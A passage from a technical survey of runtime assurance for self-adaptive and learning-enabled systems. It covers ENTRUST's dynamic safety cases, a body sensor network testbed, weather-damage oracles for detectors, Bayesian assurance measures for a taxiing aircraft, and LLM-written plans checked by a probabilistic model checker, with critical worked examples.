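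### The body sensor network experiment

Solano and colleagues simulated uncertainty about the system, its goals and its environment. In each scenario, they compared a controller that used up-to-date values in the formulas with a baseline controller that used fixed, deliberately wrong estimates.

| What happened | What the baseline assumed | Improvement in reliability | Improvement in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
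| Extra simulated patients flooded the hub with messages | The hub's reliability stays the same | 2.66 | 3.36 |
| Sampling rates didn't suit the patient | The preset rates are right | 3.04 | 9.30 |
| Sensors switched off to recharge | All sensors are available | 1.98 | 4.09 |

The improvement is the baseline's average distance from the target over the run, divided by the other controller's. In the first scenario, the baseline was on average 2.66 times as far from 90% reliability. The ratio doesn't show the size of the error, because average distances of 6 and 2 percentage points give the same result as 0.6 and 0.2. It also counts 95% reliability as no better than 85%, which makes sense for a policy that aims to save energy, but only 85% is bad for the patient.

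The results show, as expected, that a controller does better with current information than with wrong information. A simpler controller with the same measurements might have done as well, so the results don't show that a goal model is the best way to use that information. Solano and colleagues report only one run per controller in each scenario, so the variation in the ratios between runs is unknown.

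For a safety case, the most instructive result is that the managing system briefly found no adaptation that met the goals. This happened in the recharging scenario, where sensors switched off when their batteries fell below 2% and came back on at 90%. About 180 seconds into the run, three sensors were unavailable at once. The system recovered a few seconds later, once one of them had recharged.

Sensors with similar batteries and workloads tend to run out of power at similar times, so this was probably not a freak event. A safety case would have to include how often such gaps occur, how long they last, and what protects the patient in the meantime. The managing system could at least detect the gap and alert a nurse. It might also prevent some gaps by staggering recharging, if the policy allowed that.

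### Later work on the testbed

The group first tried to improve the search. In *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems*, Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) kept the formulas but divided the managing system in two. One part uses the formulas to search for a target for each component, with an adjustable starting point and step size. The other steers each component towards its target with a standard controller, whose corrections depend on the current error and the sum of recent errors. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated selection and variation, tunes the settings of both parts. On the body sensor network, the system remained stable, with overshoot and final error each at most 3%. Caldas and colleagues acknowledge that the number of combinations can still explode.

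*Body Sensor Network* (Gil, Caldas and colleagues, 2021) makes the testbed, goal model and formulas available to other researchers. The testbed's sensors are simulated and fail only when a separate program injects faults. This makes experiments repeatable and suits tests of the managing system, but it can't show how often real sensors fail or whether they fail together, which are the facts the formulas need most.

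*An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) reports three bugs in the released software, which were fixed before testing. One was that the system didn't notify its other components when a sensor switched on or off. With a bug like that, a managing system could evaluate a correct formula with the wrong context variable and count an absent sensor as contributing to reliability. The 2019 experiment used an earlier implementation, so the bug doesn't necessarily affect its results.

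Good estimates for individual tasks remain hard to get, partly because it is often easier to observe whether the whole system succeeded than which task failed. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters for Quantitative Verification* (2026) uses observations of the whole system to learn the parameters of its model.

### Using the result in an assurance case

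Such a formula can support the claim that the current configuration meets its reliability target. The assurance case still needs arguments that the goal model includes everything that matters, that the estimates are current and accurate, that the independence assumptions hold, and that the managing system acts on the result in time. Solano and colleagues don't provide these arguments. Calinescu and colleagues' ENTRUST method adds model-checking results to an assurance case while the system runs, and MoDALAS, a framework for systems with learned components, links goal models to assurance arguments.

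Solano and colleagues also leave two of the hardest kinds of uncertainty to future work. One comes from unknown parts, such as sensor X, which the goal model includes but the method does not yet handle. The other comes from rare events, including catastrophes, which may account for much of the residual risk in a medical system. The researchers tested the method on only one system, and they warn that hand-written policies may not scale when several uncertainties combine.

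The formulas also don't cover whether a task does the right thing when it succeeds. In the 2019 version of the network, the hub classes any blood oxygen saturation above 65% as low risk. *A Learning Approach to Enhance Assurances for Real-Time Self-Adaptive Systems* (Rodrigues, Caldas and colleagues, 2018) set that limit at 94% in an earlier version, and both papers attribute their limits to a domain expert. A saturation of 70% is dangerously low, but the 2019 hub would class that reading as low risk even if every sensor and the hub worked perfectly and the formula gave a reliability of 1.

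## Completing the assurance case while the system runs

The formulas of Solano and colleagues give a managing system a new reliability figure after every change, but not an argument that the new configuration is acceptable. In 2015, Denney, Habli and Pai had already proposed including such evidence in a dynamic safety case, which engineers and software keep up to date for as long as the system is in use. Earlier work on "runtime certification" monitored the assumptions behind a safety case and gave a warning when one failed. A dynamic safety case also updates the evidence and the argument. Calinescu and colleagues list its principles as continuity, updatability, proactivity, automation and formality. Proactivity means identifying in advance the facts that the evidence depends on, such as the current configuration, so that software can determine which parts of the case a change affects.

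Weyns and colleagues' perpetual assurances apply a similar idea specifically to self-adaptive systems, with more emphasis on the lifelong process that produces the evidence. One consequence is that an approval holds only as of its date. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) applies this to single decisions in a telephone network. A decision can be valid at one moment and invalid shortly afterwards because the conditions it relied on have changed, even if the software that made it committed no error.

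### ENTRUST in seven stages

ENTRUST, the method of Calinescu and colleagues, is a worked-out procedure for building a self-adaptive system together with a case of this kind. It has seven stages:

1. Engineers model the managing system, the managed system and the environment. The last two models contain unknowns, such as how often a sensor will deliver a reading.
2. They verify the model of the managing system.
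3. They fill in as much of a ready-made assurance argument as the evidence allows.
4. They assemble the managing system from the verified models.
5. They install the whole system and start it.
6. During operation, the managing system measures the unknowns, checks its adaptation options and reconfigures the managed system if necessary.
7. It inserts the results into the argument, which completes the assurance case for the new configuration.

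People carry out the first five stages with the help of tools, and the last two are automatic.

The model of the managing system consists of four timed automata, one for each step of the MAPE-K loop. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached, so it can express rules such as "give up after 2 seconds". The model checker UPPAAL checks the four automata together for nine general properties. For example, the managing system must never reach a deadlock, a state in which all its parts wait for each other, and it must eventually carry out every plan it makes. Engineers also have to prove that the system always falls back to a fail-safe mode when it finds no acceptable configuration. (An earlier draft of the method left this proof optional.)

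A small interpreter then runs the verified automata directly. This avoids translating them into program code, which could introduce errors. The interpreter has been tested extensively but not proved correct, so the guarantee is weaker for the running software than for the model.

### The argument and its placeholders

The ready-made argument is a pattern in GSN with the system-specific parts left blank. Its top claim is that the system satisfies its requirements at all times. Two claims support it: the current configuration satisfies the requirements, and if it stops doing so, the managing system will switch to one that does.

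The claim about the current configuration divides into one claim for each requirement, plus a claim that the reconfiguration machinery doesn't introduce errors. For each requirement, the argument needs evidence that the configuration meets the requirement in the model, and a claim that the managed system implements that configuration.

Calinescu and colleagues apply the pattern to an unmanned underwater vehicle that collects data with three sensors. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. The placeholders fall into two groups, depending on when the evidence becomes available:

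| Claim about the vehicle | Evidence | Available |
|---|---|---|
| The managing system never deadlocks and completes its work | UPPAAL proof | Before deployment |
| The vehicle stops if no suitable configuration is found within 2 seconds | UPPAAL proof | Before deployment |
| It takes at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres | Probabilistic model checking | After each reconfiguration |
| Its sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres | Probabilistic model checking | After each reconfiguration |
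| No other suitable configuration costs less | Comparison of all options | After each reconfiguration |

The lower three claims can only be completed while the system runs because they depend on how fast the sensors are working then. The software therefore fills in the configuration and the results each time, while the fail-safe branch stays the same. It also stores every version of the case, so an auditor can later check why the vehicle was using a particular configuration. In systems under human supervision, an operator can read the new version before approving a major change.

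### One sensor fails

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking 4 readings a second. Sensor 3 then slows to 1 reading a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors now take only about 18 readings in that distance. That would be too few even if all of them were accurate, and according to the model only 13 are.

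The monitoring step detects the new rate and triggers the analysis. The managing system puts the rate into its model of the sensors, a continuous-time Markov chain in which events such as readings happen at random with a given average rate. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then evaluates 147 options, which combine seven sets of sensors with 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. The analysis discards every option that breaks the measurement or energy limit. It then picks the remaining option with the lowest sum of the energy in joules and 200 divided by the speed, which penalises both high energy use and slow travel.

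The best option is to use sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. Sensor 1 takes 5 readings a second, and the two together take about 28 in the 3.1 seconds it now takes to travel 10 metres. Of those, 21 are accurate. The readings use about 77 joules, which leaves enough energy under the limit to switch sensors. The planner switches on sensor 1, switches off sensor 3, and then changes the speed. This order keeps at least two sensors running throughout. The software writes the new configuration into the claims and "21 measurements" into the evidence.

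If no option had met both limits, or if the analysis had taken more than 2 seconds, the vehicle would have stopped and waited for a sensor to recover or for instructions from an operator.

Some claims in the completed case are stronger than their evidence. The requirement is for at least 20 measurements in every 10 metres, but PRISM's figure of 21 is an average. If accurate readings arrive at random, as in the model, and average 21 per 10-metre stretch, about 38% of stretches will contain fewer than 20. Real sensors probably take readings more regularly, which would reduce that share but not to zero. The claim should either refer to the average or be supported by a calculation of how often a stretch has fewer than 20.

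The words "at all times" in the top claim are also too strong, because the vehicle misses its target between the sensor's failure and the switch. The formula for the fail-safe rule requires only that the managing system *eventually* plans a stop after 2 seconds. It sets no deadline for the plan or for the vehicle's response. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 10 metres in those 2 seconds, before it starts to slow down.

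### Tests on the vehicle and a trading system

Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on a simulator of the vehicle and on a prototype currency-trading system based on one a European broker uses. The trading system combines six services, including market data, technical analysis and order placement, and can choose between two providers for each. It has to complete at least 90% of its runs successfully and respond within 5 seconds, at the lowest cost. If it finds no suitable combination of providers within 2 seconds, it skips the order service and doesn't trade.

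The vehicle went through 2,100 simulated seconds of sensor failures and recoveries. When sensors 2 and 3 both slowed down, the managing system used only sensor 1 and slowed the vehicle to about 2 metres per second, which gave that sensor more time to take readings. If the starting configuration had stayed fixed, the vehicle would have collected only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres in the three periods of failure. Keeping all three sensors on would have provided enough accurate measurements but exceeded the energy limit. Calinescu and colleagues also ran 120 experiments with three to six sensors and random values for energy use and cost weights. The managing system found a suitable configuration whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

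The trading system met a similar series of problems. In one, the reliability of a market-data provider fell from 0.976 to 0.9. The system switched to the more expensive provider, and switched back when the first one recovered. The assurance case for that last configuration records a calculated reliability of 0.926.

Proving each general property took several minutes, and never more than 12, which hardly matters before deployment. On an ordinary laptop, the checks during operation took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle's 147 options and less than 2 seconds for the trading system's 64. That is close to the 2-second limit, and the time rises exponentially with the size of the system. A vehicle with six sensors would have 1,323 options, and checking them at 10 milliseconds each would take over 13 seconds. With five providers for each service, the trading system would have 15,625 options,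 and checking them at 30 milliseconds each would take nearly 8 minutes. A system that ran out of time would still enter its fail-safe mode, so slow checking would mainly make it less useful rather than less safe. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of options. In an earlier version of the vehicle, storing recent results and checking likely future configurations in advance had made checking more than ten times faster in many scenarios.

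These tests show the procedure works from end to end in two quite different systems. They are weaker evidence that the resulting assurance cases are good. Calinescu and colleagues judged the cases themselves, against general guidance from safety standards, and no regulator or independent assessor took part. All the failures were simulated and were of kinds the models already included.

### What the completed case takes for granted

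ENTRUST assumes that the managed system works correctly and that its requirements are right and complete. The argument pattern has places for both claims, but engineers have to support them by ordinary means. If the speed control jams, the vehicle may keep moving even though the managing system correctly ordered it to stop.

The models also have to match reality. This assumption is easier to miss in the argument because it falls under a broad claim that the engineers followed a suitable development process. If the model overstates the sensors' accuracy at high speed, as in Diemert and Weber's scenario for a similar vehicle, the software will enter a wrong number as new evidence, and its recent date might make a reader less suspicious.

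The vehicle has little margin for such errors. At 3.2 metres per second, it needs about 71% of its readings to be accurate, and the figure in the model is about 75%.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

One remedy is to give the model checker a range for each uncertain quantity. It then calculates the best and worst results for values within those ranges, and a claim counts as verified only if the worst result is acceptable.

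Suppose the 75% comes from 200 trial readings at that speed, 150 of them accurate (these counts are invented). An assessor who starts by treating all possible accuracies as equally likely can then be 95% sure that the true accuracy is between 68.6% and 80.5%. At 28.1 readings per 10 metres, that gives an average of between 19.3 and 22.6 accurate readings. The single estimate is still 21, but the interval includes values below 20, and there is about a 12% chance that the true average is below 20. The managing system should therefore reject this configuration or slow down. With 750 accurate readings out of 1,000, the interval would shrink to between 20.3 and 21.8, and the same configuration would pass.

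The rates of rare events are harder to estimate, because there may be no observations at all. If a vehicle has never been lost, the simplest estimate of its loss rate is zero, and the model would then predict no losses. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues use Bayesian learning to estimate ranges for such rates when verifying robots. Broadly, this combines the operating record with what the engineers can justify claiming beforehand.

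For instance, suppose engineers are 90% sure that the vehicle's fatal fault rate is at most one per 10,000 hours, and certain that it is at most one per 100 hours. The vehicle has since run for 1,000 hours without a fatal fault. Many probability distributions fit the engineers' two statements, and updating them on the 1,000 hours gives expected rates from almost zero to 1.4 faults per 10,000 hours. For a 10-hour mission, the worst case is a chance of loss of about 0.14%. If the engineers had been only 50% sure of the one-per-10,000-hours limit, the worst case would be nearly three times as high with the same operating record. The safety case therefore has to justify the engineers' initial confidence as well as report the record.

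Intervals make the system more cautious, so it stops more often and completes missions more slowly while data are scarce. They also cover only the quantities that engineers included in the model. If cloudy water makes all the sensors inaccurate at once and the model treats them as independent, wider ranges for each sensor may not reveal the problem.

### Checking plans that a language model wrote

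In ENTRUST, engineers decide in advance which options the managing system can choose from. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new ones. The main example is a simulated robot that must visit three places in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 0.3 probability of sending the robot off to one side. The language model writes a short list of rules, such as "take a step that brings you closer to the next goal, unless you could slip into the obstacle's path". The rules refer to features such as closeness to the next goal rather than particular squares, so the same list can work on many maps.

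Before each run, the managing system builds a model of the new map, and PRISM calculates how the current rule list would perform on it in the worst case. If the list fails, the managing system tries the others in its library, and if they fail too, it has the language model generate a new one. PRISM's results then go back to the language model as feedback. If no list passes, the robot doesn't start. In one example, a list had a probability of 0.793 of reaching the goals in the right order, just below the required 0.8, and its replacement had a probability of 0.822.

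Claude Haiku 5.5's rule lists passed on 91% of new random maps and 89% of maps with a common layout, most of them larger than any map it had seen. The best alternative on the random maps, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77% of the random maps and 60% of those with a common layout. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with about 13 minutes to generate a new one. Stored lists alone were enough for about 85% of the runs in three hand-picked sequences of maps. The method did worse on Pac-Man, where no rule list passed in games longer than 20 steps.

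Arya and colleagues don't build an assurance case, but their results could fill a placeholder in one. The argument would have the advantage of needing no claim about how well the language model reasons, because it would rely on the check, as a safety case for Type III adaptation has to do anyway. The model of each map still has to be right, and Arya and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to exact models. The lower and upper bounds that PRISM produces here for each probability limit the error in the calculation, not in the model. The required probabilities matter just as much, since a rule list could pass even if the robot hit the obstacle in up to 30% of runs on the way to a single goal. That limit is reasonable for a benchmark, but hardly for a robot in a corridor full of people.

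### When there is little time to check

A robot can wait a few seconds before it sets out, but some managing systems have to act much faster. Belter and Głąbowski consider mobile networks in which several AI programs adjust the same radio equipment, some of them in loops that last between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The check has to share that time with everything else in the loop:

time to decide + time to check + time to act ≤ length of the loop.

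If a loop lasts 100 milliseconds, with 60 for the decision and 20 for carrying it out, 20 milliseconds remain for the check. That would be enough time to check about two of the 147 options in ENTRUST's analysis of the underwater vehicle.

Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose a quick check before each action and a slower analysis that runs alongside and whose results improve later checks. The quick check compares the current state of the network with the assumptions behind the decision. For example, one program may decide to switch off a radio carrier because traffic is low, but another predicts a surge in demand before the order takes effect. The check finds that the assumption of low traffic no longer holds and reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

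When two programs conflict and time runs out, the proposed default is to block the lower-priority action and let the other proceed. That settles the conflict but doesn't show that the remaining action is safe. The proposal includes no measurements, so it is unknown how much checking would fit into the fastest loops. For these, it may be more realistic to prove a fixed set of actions safe beforehand and leave only a simple test of conditions for run time.

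Safety and security can also conflict. Jahan (2020), in *MAPE-K/MAPE-SAC*, adds a second control loop for security alongside the usual one for function and performance. The second loop uses a network of security assurance cases, which are arguments that the system complies with security controls from the American standards body NIST. The two loops have to coordinate because a change that helps one can harm the other. For instance, a rescue drone that switches to stronger encryption during an attack might send its position too slowly for other drones to avoid it. Jahan illustrates the interaction with two independent systems that cooperate in search and rescue after a natural disaster.

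### Keeping the argument current after an update

ENTRUST updates the case when the system reconfigures itself, but people also change the software and its requirements. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework that covers design, operation and later updates in one argument. They attach machine-readable labels to the claims in a GSN diagram. A label can specify the monitor that checks an assumption, the lowest acceptable confidence in a claim, or the estimated cost of producing the claim's evidence again.

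The software reopens a claim if a monitor detects a violation or confidence in the claim drops below its threshold. After an update, engineers use the labels to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which evidence to renew first. This could take much less work than reviewing the whole case, if the labels record every dependency. The confidence thresholds also need care, because many methods for calculating confidence have given implausible results.

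So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part. Their software regenerates the relevant parts of the argument whenever the properties or results in PRISM change. People must still manually link the results of a second model checker, which covers the robot's logical behaviour. Automatic regeneration prevents the common error of citing an outdated result in a safety case, but it does not establish whether the new result supports the claim.

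Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down when the dose rate passes one limit, and above a higher limit it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. A model checker can prove that the robot always halts above the higher limit. The safety case must also show that halting is the safe response, although it leaves the robot in a highly radioactive place and may require a person to go in after it.

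## Experiments with learned components in simulators and test vehicles

The model checkers described so far work with quantities that the managing system can measure, such as how many readings a sensor takes per second. A learned component is harder to check while it runs. When an image detector misses a pedestrian, it still returns an ordinary list of objects, and the managing system can't detect the error from the list. It needs a separate estimate of how reliable the detector is at that moment. Researchers have tried several ways of producing this estimate, mostly in simulators and under weather and lighting they chose.

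### An assurance case that triggers adaptations

ENTRUST completes the assurance case for a configuration after choosing it, whereas *AC-ROS* (Cheng, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to decide when to adapt. Engineers draw the argument in GSN and attach utility functions, which turn measurements such as speed or battery level into a score between 0 and 1. The managing system evaluates these functions during operation and switches to another prepared configuration if the case no longer holds.

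Cheng and colleagues tested AC-ROS on EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale vehicle whose software uses the Robot Operating System, a popular platform for connecting the parts of a robot. The test shows that a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram can guide adaptation in real robot software. But the vehicle reacts only to problems included in the diagram, and AC-ROS doesn't address uncertainty about learned components.

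### A second network that predicts failures

In *MoDALAS*, Langford, Chan and colleagues (2023), from the same group at Michigan State University, address that problem. Their example is a building-site rover, also at one-fifth scale, that uses a learned detector to avoid people and objects. The detector's training images show mostly clear weather, so it may miss people or objects in dust, rain or glare. A second neural network, the "behaviour oracle", uses each camera image to predict how badly the conditions will affect the detector.

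Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, explains how to train such an oracle:

1. Engineers describe a type of weather by a few parameters. For rain, these include its angle, density and intensity.
2. Software draws many versions of this weather onto ordinary photographs and runs the detector on them. It records how far recall, the share of objects that the detector finds, falls below its value on the unaltered photographs.
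3. An evolutionary search keeps versions that look different from each other but do similar damage, until there are equally many for each category of damage.
4. The oracle trains on the altered photographs. It learns to estimate the weather parameters and to predict the category of damage from them.

The search matters because random sampling spreads examples very unevenly across categories. Langford estimates that random sampling would need about 24,000 versions of lens flare on photographs from Waymo's self-driving cars to find 400 in each of three categories, whereas the search needed about 1,400.

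Langford then tested the oracles on photographs with random simulated weather. The three categories were a drop of more than 5% in overall recall, a drop of more than 1% in recall for pedestrians, and neither. The percentages below are accuracies averaged over the three categories, so guessing would score about 33%. KITTI is another collection of road photographs.

| Condition | KITTI, search | KITTI, random sampling | Waymo, search | Waymo, random sampling |
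|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88% | 63% | 85% | 80% |
| Lens flare | 82% | 70% | 67% | 51% |
| Raindrop on the lens | 86% | 78% | 73% | 63% |
| Rainfall | 63% | 58% | 60% | 49% |

The search gives better oracles in every row, but some have weaknesses that the averages don't show and that would matter on a real vehicle. On the KITTI photographs, the rainfall oracle recognised only 27% of harmless rain as harmless, so a vehicle that relied on it would often slow down unnecessarily. On the Waymo photographs, the lens-flare oracle correctly identified only 40% of the flares that mainly affected pedestrian detection. The accuracy figures don't show how often it mistook the others for the more general kind of damage, which would still make the vehicle cautious, or for harmless flares, which would not.

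A prediction of "no damage" also doesn't mean the detector works well, so a safety case needs a separate claim that the detector is good enough in clear weather. On clear KITTI photographs, Langford's detector found only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists. If light fog left that figure unchanged, the correct category would be "expected successful detection".

### How the prediction changes the rover's behaviour

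MoDALAS sorts predictions for the rover into slightly different categories. A loss of recall below 5% counts as "little impact", a loss from 5% to 10% as "degraded", and anything higher as "compromised". In the goal model, the last two are obstacles, each with a further goal that resolves it. The rover must drive more slowly and keep further from objects if the detector is degraded, and must stop if the detector is compromised.

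The managing system converts the goal model into one logical expression, then evaluates it using the current measurements and the oracle's prediction. If an obstacle applies and the rover isn't yet meeting the goal that resolves it, the managing system selects a prepared response. It translates the response into settings for the rover's path planner and waits for a safe moment to apply them, since halting during a fast turn could cause an accident. The result of the evaluation also serves as evidence in a GSN assurance case for the claim that the rover still meets its requirements as conditions change.

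In one scenario, a lorry raises a cloud of dust as the rover approaches a construction worker. The oracle predicts degraded detection, and the rover slows down and keeps farther away from people until the dust settles. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the camera, and the rover stops until the glare has passed.

A third scenario applies RELAX, a vocabulary for requirements that a system may partly meet, to braking. The original goal model requires a friction reading of 2 newtons and a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals, and small deviations make the rover respond as if its brakes might fail. The relaxed version accepts any friction reading above about 1.75 newtons, which avoids needless interventions caused by sensor noise. However, engineers using RELAX are not supposed to relax safety requirements, and enough braking power to avoid a collision seems to be one. The safety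 case would have to show that the rover can still stop in time at the lower reading.

Langford and colleagues integrated the software into a laboratory rover, but pandemic restrictions prevented a full-scale trial on a building site. They describe the intended responses but do not measure how many collisions or needless stops would result. Nearly all the evidence about the oracles comes from weather drawn onto photographs. Langford also shows two photographs with real raindrops on the lens, and the oracle detected the problem in both, but two are far too few to estimate how often an oracle is right in real rain.

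### The chance that an aircraft stays near the centreline

A managing system can also estimate the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the detector's performance. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) does this for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and an ordinary controller steers by these estimates. The claim is that the aircraft is always less than 2 metres from the centreline.

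Asaadi and colleagues turn the claim into an "assurance measure", the probability that it holds given everything observed so far. They calculate it with a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayesian network with a copy of its variables for each moment. The unknown variable is the true distance from the centreline, which they divide into nine intervals. It depends on

- the true distance a moment earlier, because the aircraft can't jump sideways;
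- the neural network's earlier estimates, because the controller steered by them;
- the current camera image, which a separate set of 280 decision trees converts into a probability for each interval;
- a warning that the image is unlike the training images, in which case the image counts for less.

The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven intervals within 2 metres. In one test it was about 95%. The model also predicts the aircraft's position for the next 2 seconds, roughly how long it could take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability of being beyond the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system translates the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

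The experiments used a commercial flight simulator with different weather and times of day. Asaadi and colleagues compared the Bayesian model with the neural network's own distance estimate. In the table, a violation is a moment when the aircraft was actually at least 2 metres off, and a false alarm is a report of a violation when there was none. The neural network in the first three rows was trained on afternoon images, and the one in the last two rows on clear-weather images.

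| Test conditions | Violations noticed by the neural network | Violations noticed by the Bayesian model | False alarms from the neural network | False alarms from the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

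The most striking result is in the fourth row, where the neural network almost never detected that the aircraft was off course and the Bayesian model nearly always did. However, the Bayesian model also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the safe situations, and at 11:45 it still missed one violation in five.

The decision trees estimate the position from the same images as the neural network, so the Bayesian model contains a second learned position estimator, and much of the improvement may come from that. The results therefore don't show that adding a probability calculation to a neural network is enough to reveal its mistakes. Asaadi and colleagues also don't say how many violations each percentage is based on, which makes the perfect scores hard to interpret.

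The 30% threshold is also too high to guard against unfamiliar observations. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to spread its probability evenly when the observations are unlike its training data. Two of the nine intervals lie beyond 2 metres, so an even spread gives a violation probability of 2/9, or about 22%. The system would therefore still accept the claim when the model's output carried no information about the aircraft's position. The system also uses a narrower limit of 1.43 metres, and an even spread gives a 44% probability that the aircraft is beyond it, which might make the aircraft slow down. Uncertainty about the position should lead to a cautious command, so the threshold for such a model should be lower than the violation probability given by an even spread.

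The measure also refers to a single moment, so a 95% probability of being within 2 metres now does not imply a 95% probability of staying there for the whole taxi. The 2-metre claim is about reliability rather than safety, since the accident to prevent is leaving the runway. The safety case still needs an argument that links the 2-metre claim to that accident.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) considers assurance of the learned component separately. This can support the component's approval before operation, but an accurate position estimate doesn't guarantee a safe path, because the controller may respond to it badly. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) also studies camera-based taxiing, and combines statistical analysis with monitoring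 during operation.

### Updating confidence every ten frames

The aircraft's assurance measure describes the current situation, so a minute of good taxiing doesn't strengthen the claim for the next day. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues instead use the operating record to adjust their confidence in a claim, here that the traffic-cone detector performs well enough. Their initial confidence comes from the detector's test results, with some uncertainty added by hand.

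The claim has a safety performance indicator attached to it. For each camera frame, software compares the detector's output with the actual cones within a set distance. If the detector misses at least half of them, the frame counts as a violation. After ten frames, the software converts the numbers of frames with and without violations into values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and updates the claim in two steps.

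The software first adds the new frames to the earlier evidence, which always reduces uncertainty. It then applies the refuting challenger as a penalty, moving more belief to disbelief the more violations there were in the ten frames. The table assumes that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the indicator, the simplest rule that fits this description. The starting values come from the earlier example in which an assessor raised the uncertainty to 0.2.

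| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| After ten good frames | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| After seven good and three bad frames, without the penalty | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| After seven good and three bad frames, with the penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Without the penalty, this would be ordinary Bayesian updating, in which good and bad frames add up. Three bad frames after thousands of good ones would then hardly change the estimate, although they might be the first sign that something has gone wrong. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues added the penalty so that confidence drops at once and recovers slowly.

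Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. In one drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered, and by the end it was lower but less uncertain than at the start. In a stretch without violations, belief rose steadily. A short drive at night left considerable uncertainty because it produced few observations. These drives show that the rule responds as intended, but the researchers didn't test whether lower confidence corresponded to greater danger, or whether the penalty gave a more useful warning than Bayesian updating would have.

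The penalty can make belief fall as the record grows, even when the detector's performance stays the same. Suppose every hundredth frame is bad. Under the table's rule, each bad frame removes a twelfth of the belief however long the record is, while good frames add less and less as it grows. Belief falls to about 0.63 after 1,000 frames and about 0.11 after 10,000. Bayesian updating would give about 0.99 both times. The result is useful as an alarm, but nobody should use it in a risk formula as the probability that the claim is true. Gradually discounting old evidence, which Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest for indicators that update rarely, would probably help too.

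The indicator is lenient. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never violate it, even though the original test showed a recall of almost 96%. Frames with no cones in range count as good, so driving along an empty road raises confidence in the cone detector. A better version would skip those frames and use a threshold closer to the performance the claim requires.

The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the others. At 20 frames a second, a group lasts half a second, so the same half-hidden cone could easily stay in view for several groups. The software would then count a single difficult or easy scene as several independent pieces of evidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model this dependence. A more basic obstacle is that the monitor gets the position of every cone from the simulator. A car on a real motorway would need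 another way to find out which cones its detector had missed.

### Linking the detector to hazards and weather

Whether a missed cone is dangerous depends on the car's speed and what is behind the cone. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) therefore starts from the hazard. The paper's system parks a car without a driver, and the car must never hit a pedestrian while moving.

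Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance trace how a collision could happen, for example when an object hides a pedestrian, the detector fails and the brakes act too late. Each event depends on conditions such as fog, lighting, speed or a wet road, and these conditions define the operational domain. They draw the events as a fault tree, which shows the combinations of causes that lead to the hazard, and convert it into a Bayesian network. They then add to the Bayesian network how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how adequate the tests were, and how uncertain the detector is. They estimate the detector's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts of its neural network switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary.

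While the car drives, the software enters the current weather, road type and speed into the Bayesian network, which calculates a confidence value. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in the CARLA simulator with a program that changed the weather during the drive. They did not compare the confidence value with a simpler measure or report whether it falls before the detector makes mistakes, so the demonstration shows only that the calculation can run inside a simulated car.

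Researchers have also used simulated drives of a self-parking car to learn the limits of its operational domain, but some of the resulting rules look wrong. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes every speed above 43.8 km/h, while another includes speeds above 56.6 km/h if there isn't too much rain. Both speeds are also too high for parking. Rules learned from simulations can reflect chance patterns in the data, so engineers need to review them before a safety case relies on them.

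The confidence value doesn't measure risk, because it doesn't include how often people step in front of the car or how badly a collision would injure them. A bow-tie diagram can add this information. It has a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths between them. ReSonAte, a framework from 2021, recalculates the risk from such a diagram while the system runs.

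Suppose a pedestrian steps into the path of a parking car twice in every 1,000 trips. (These numbers are invented.) Detection and braking prevent a collision in 99.9% of cases in clear weather and in 98% of cases in fog, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries per million trips is then

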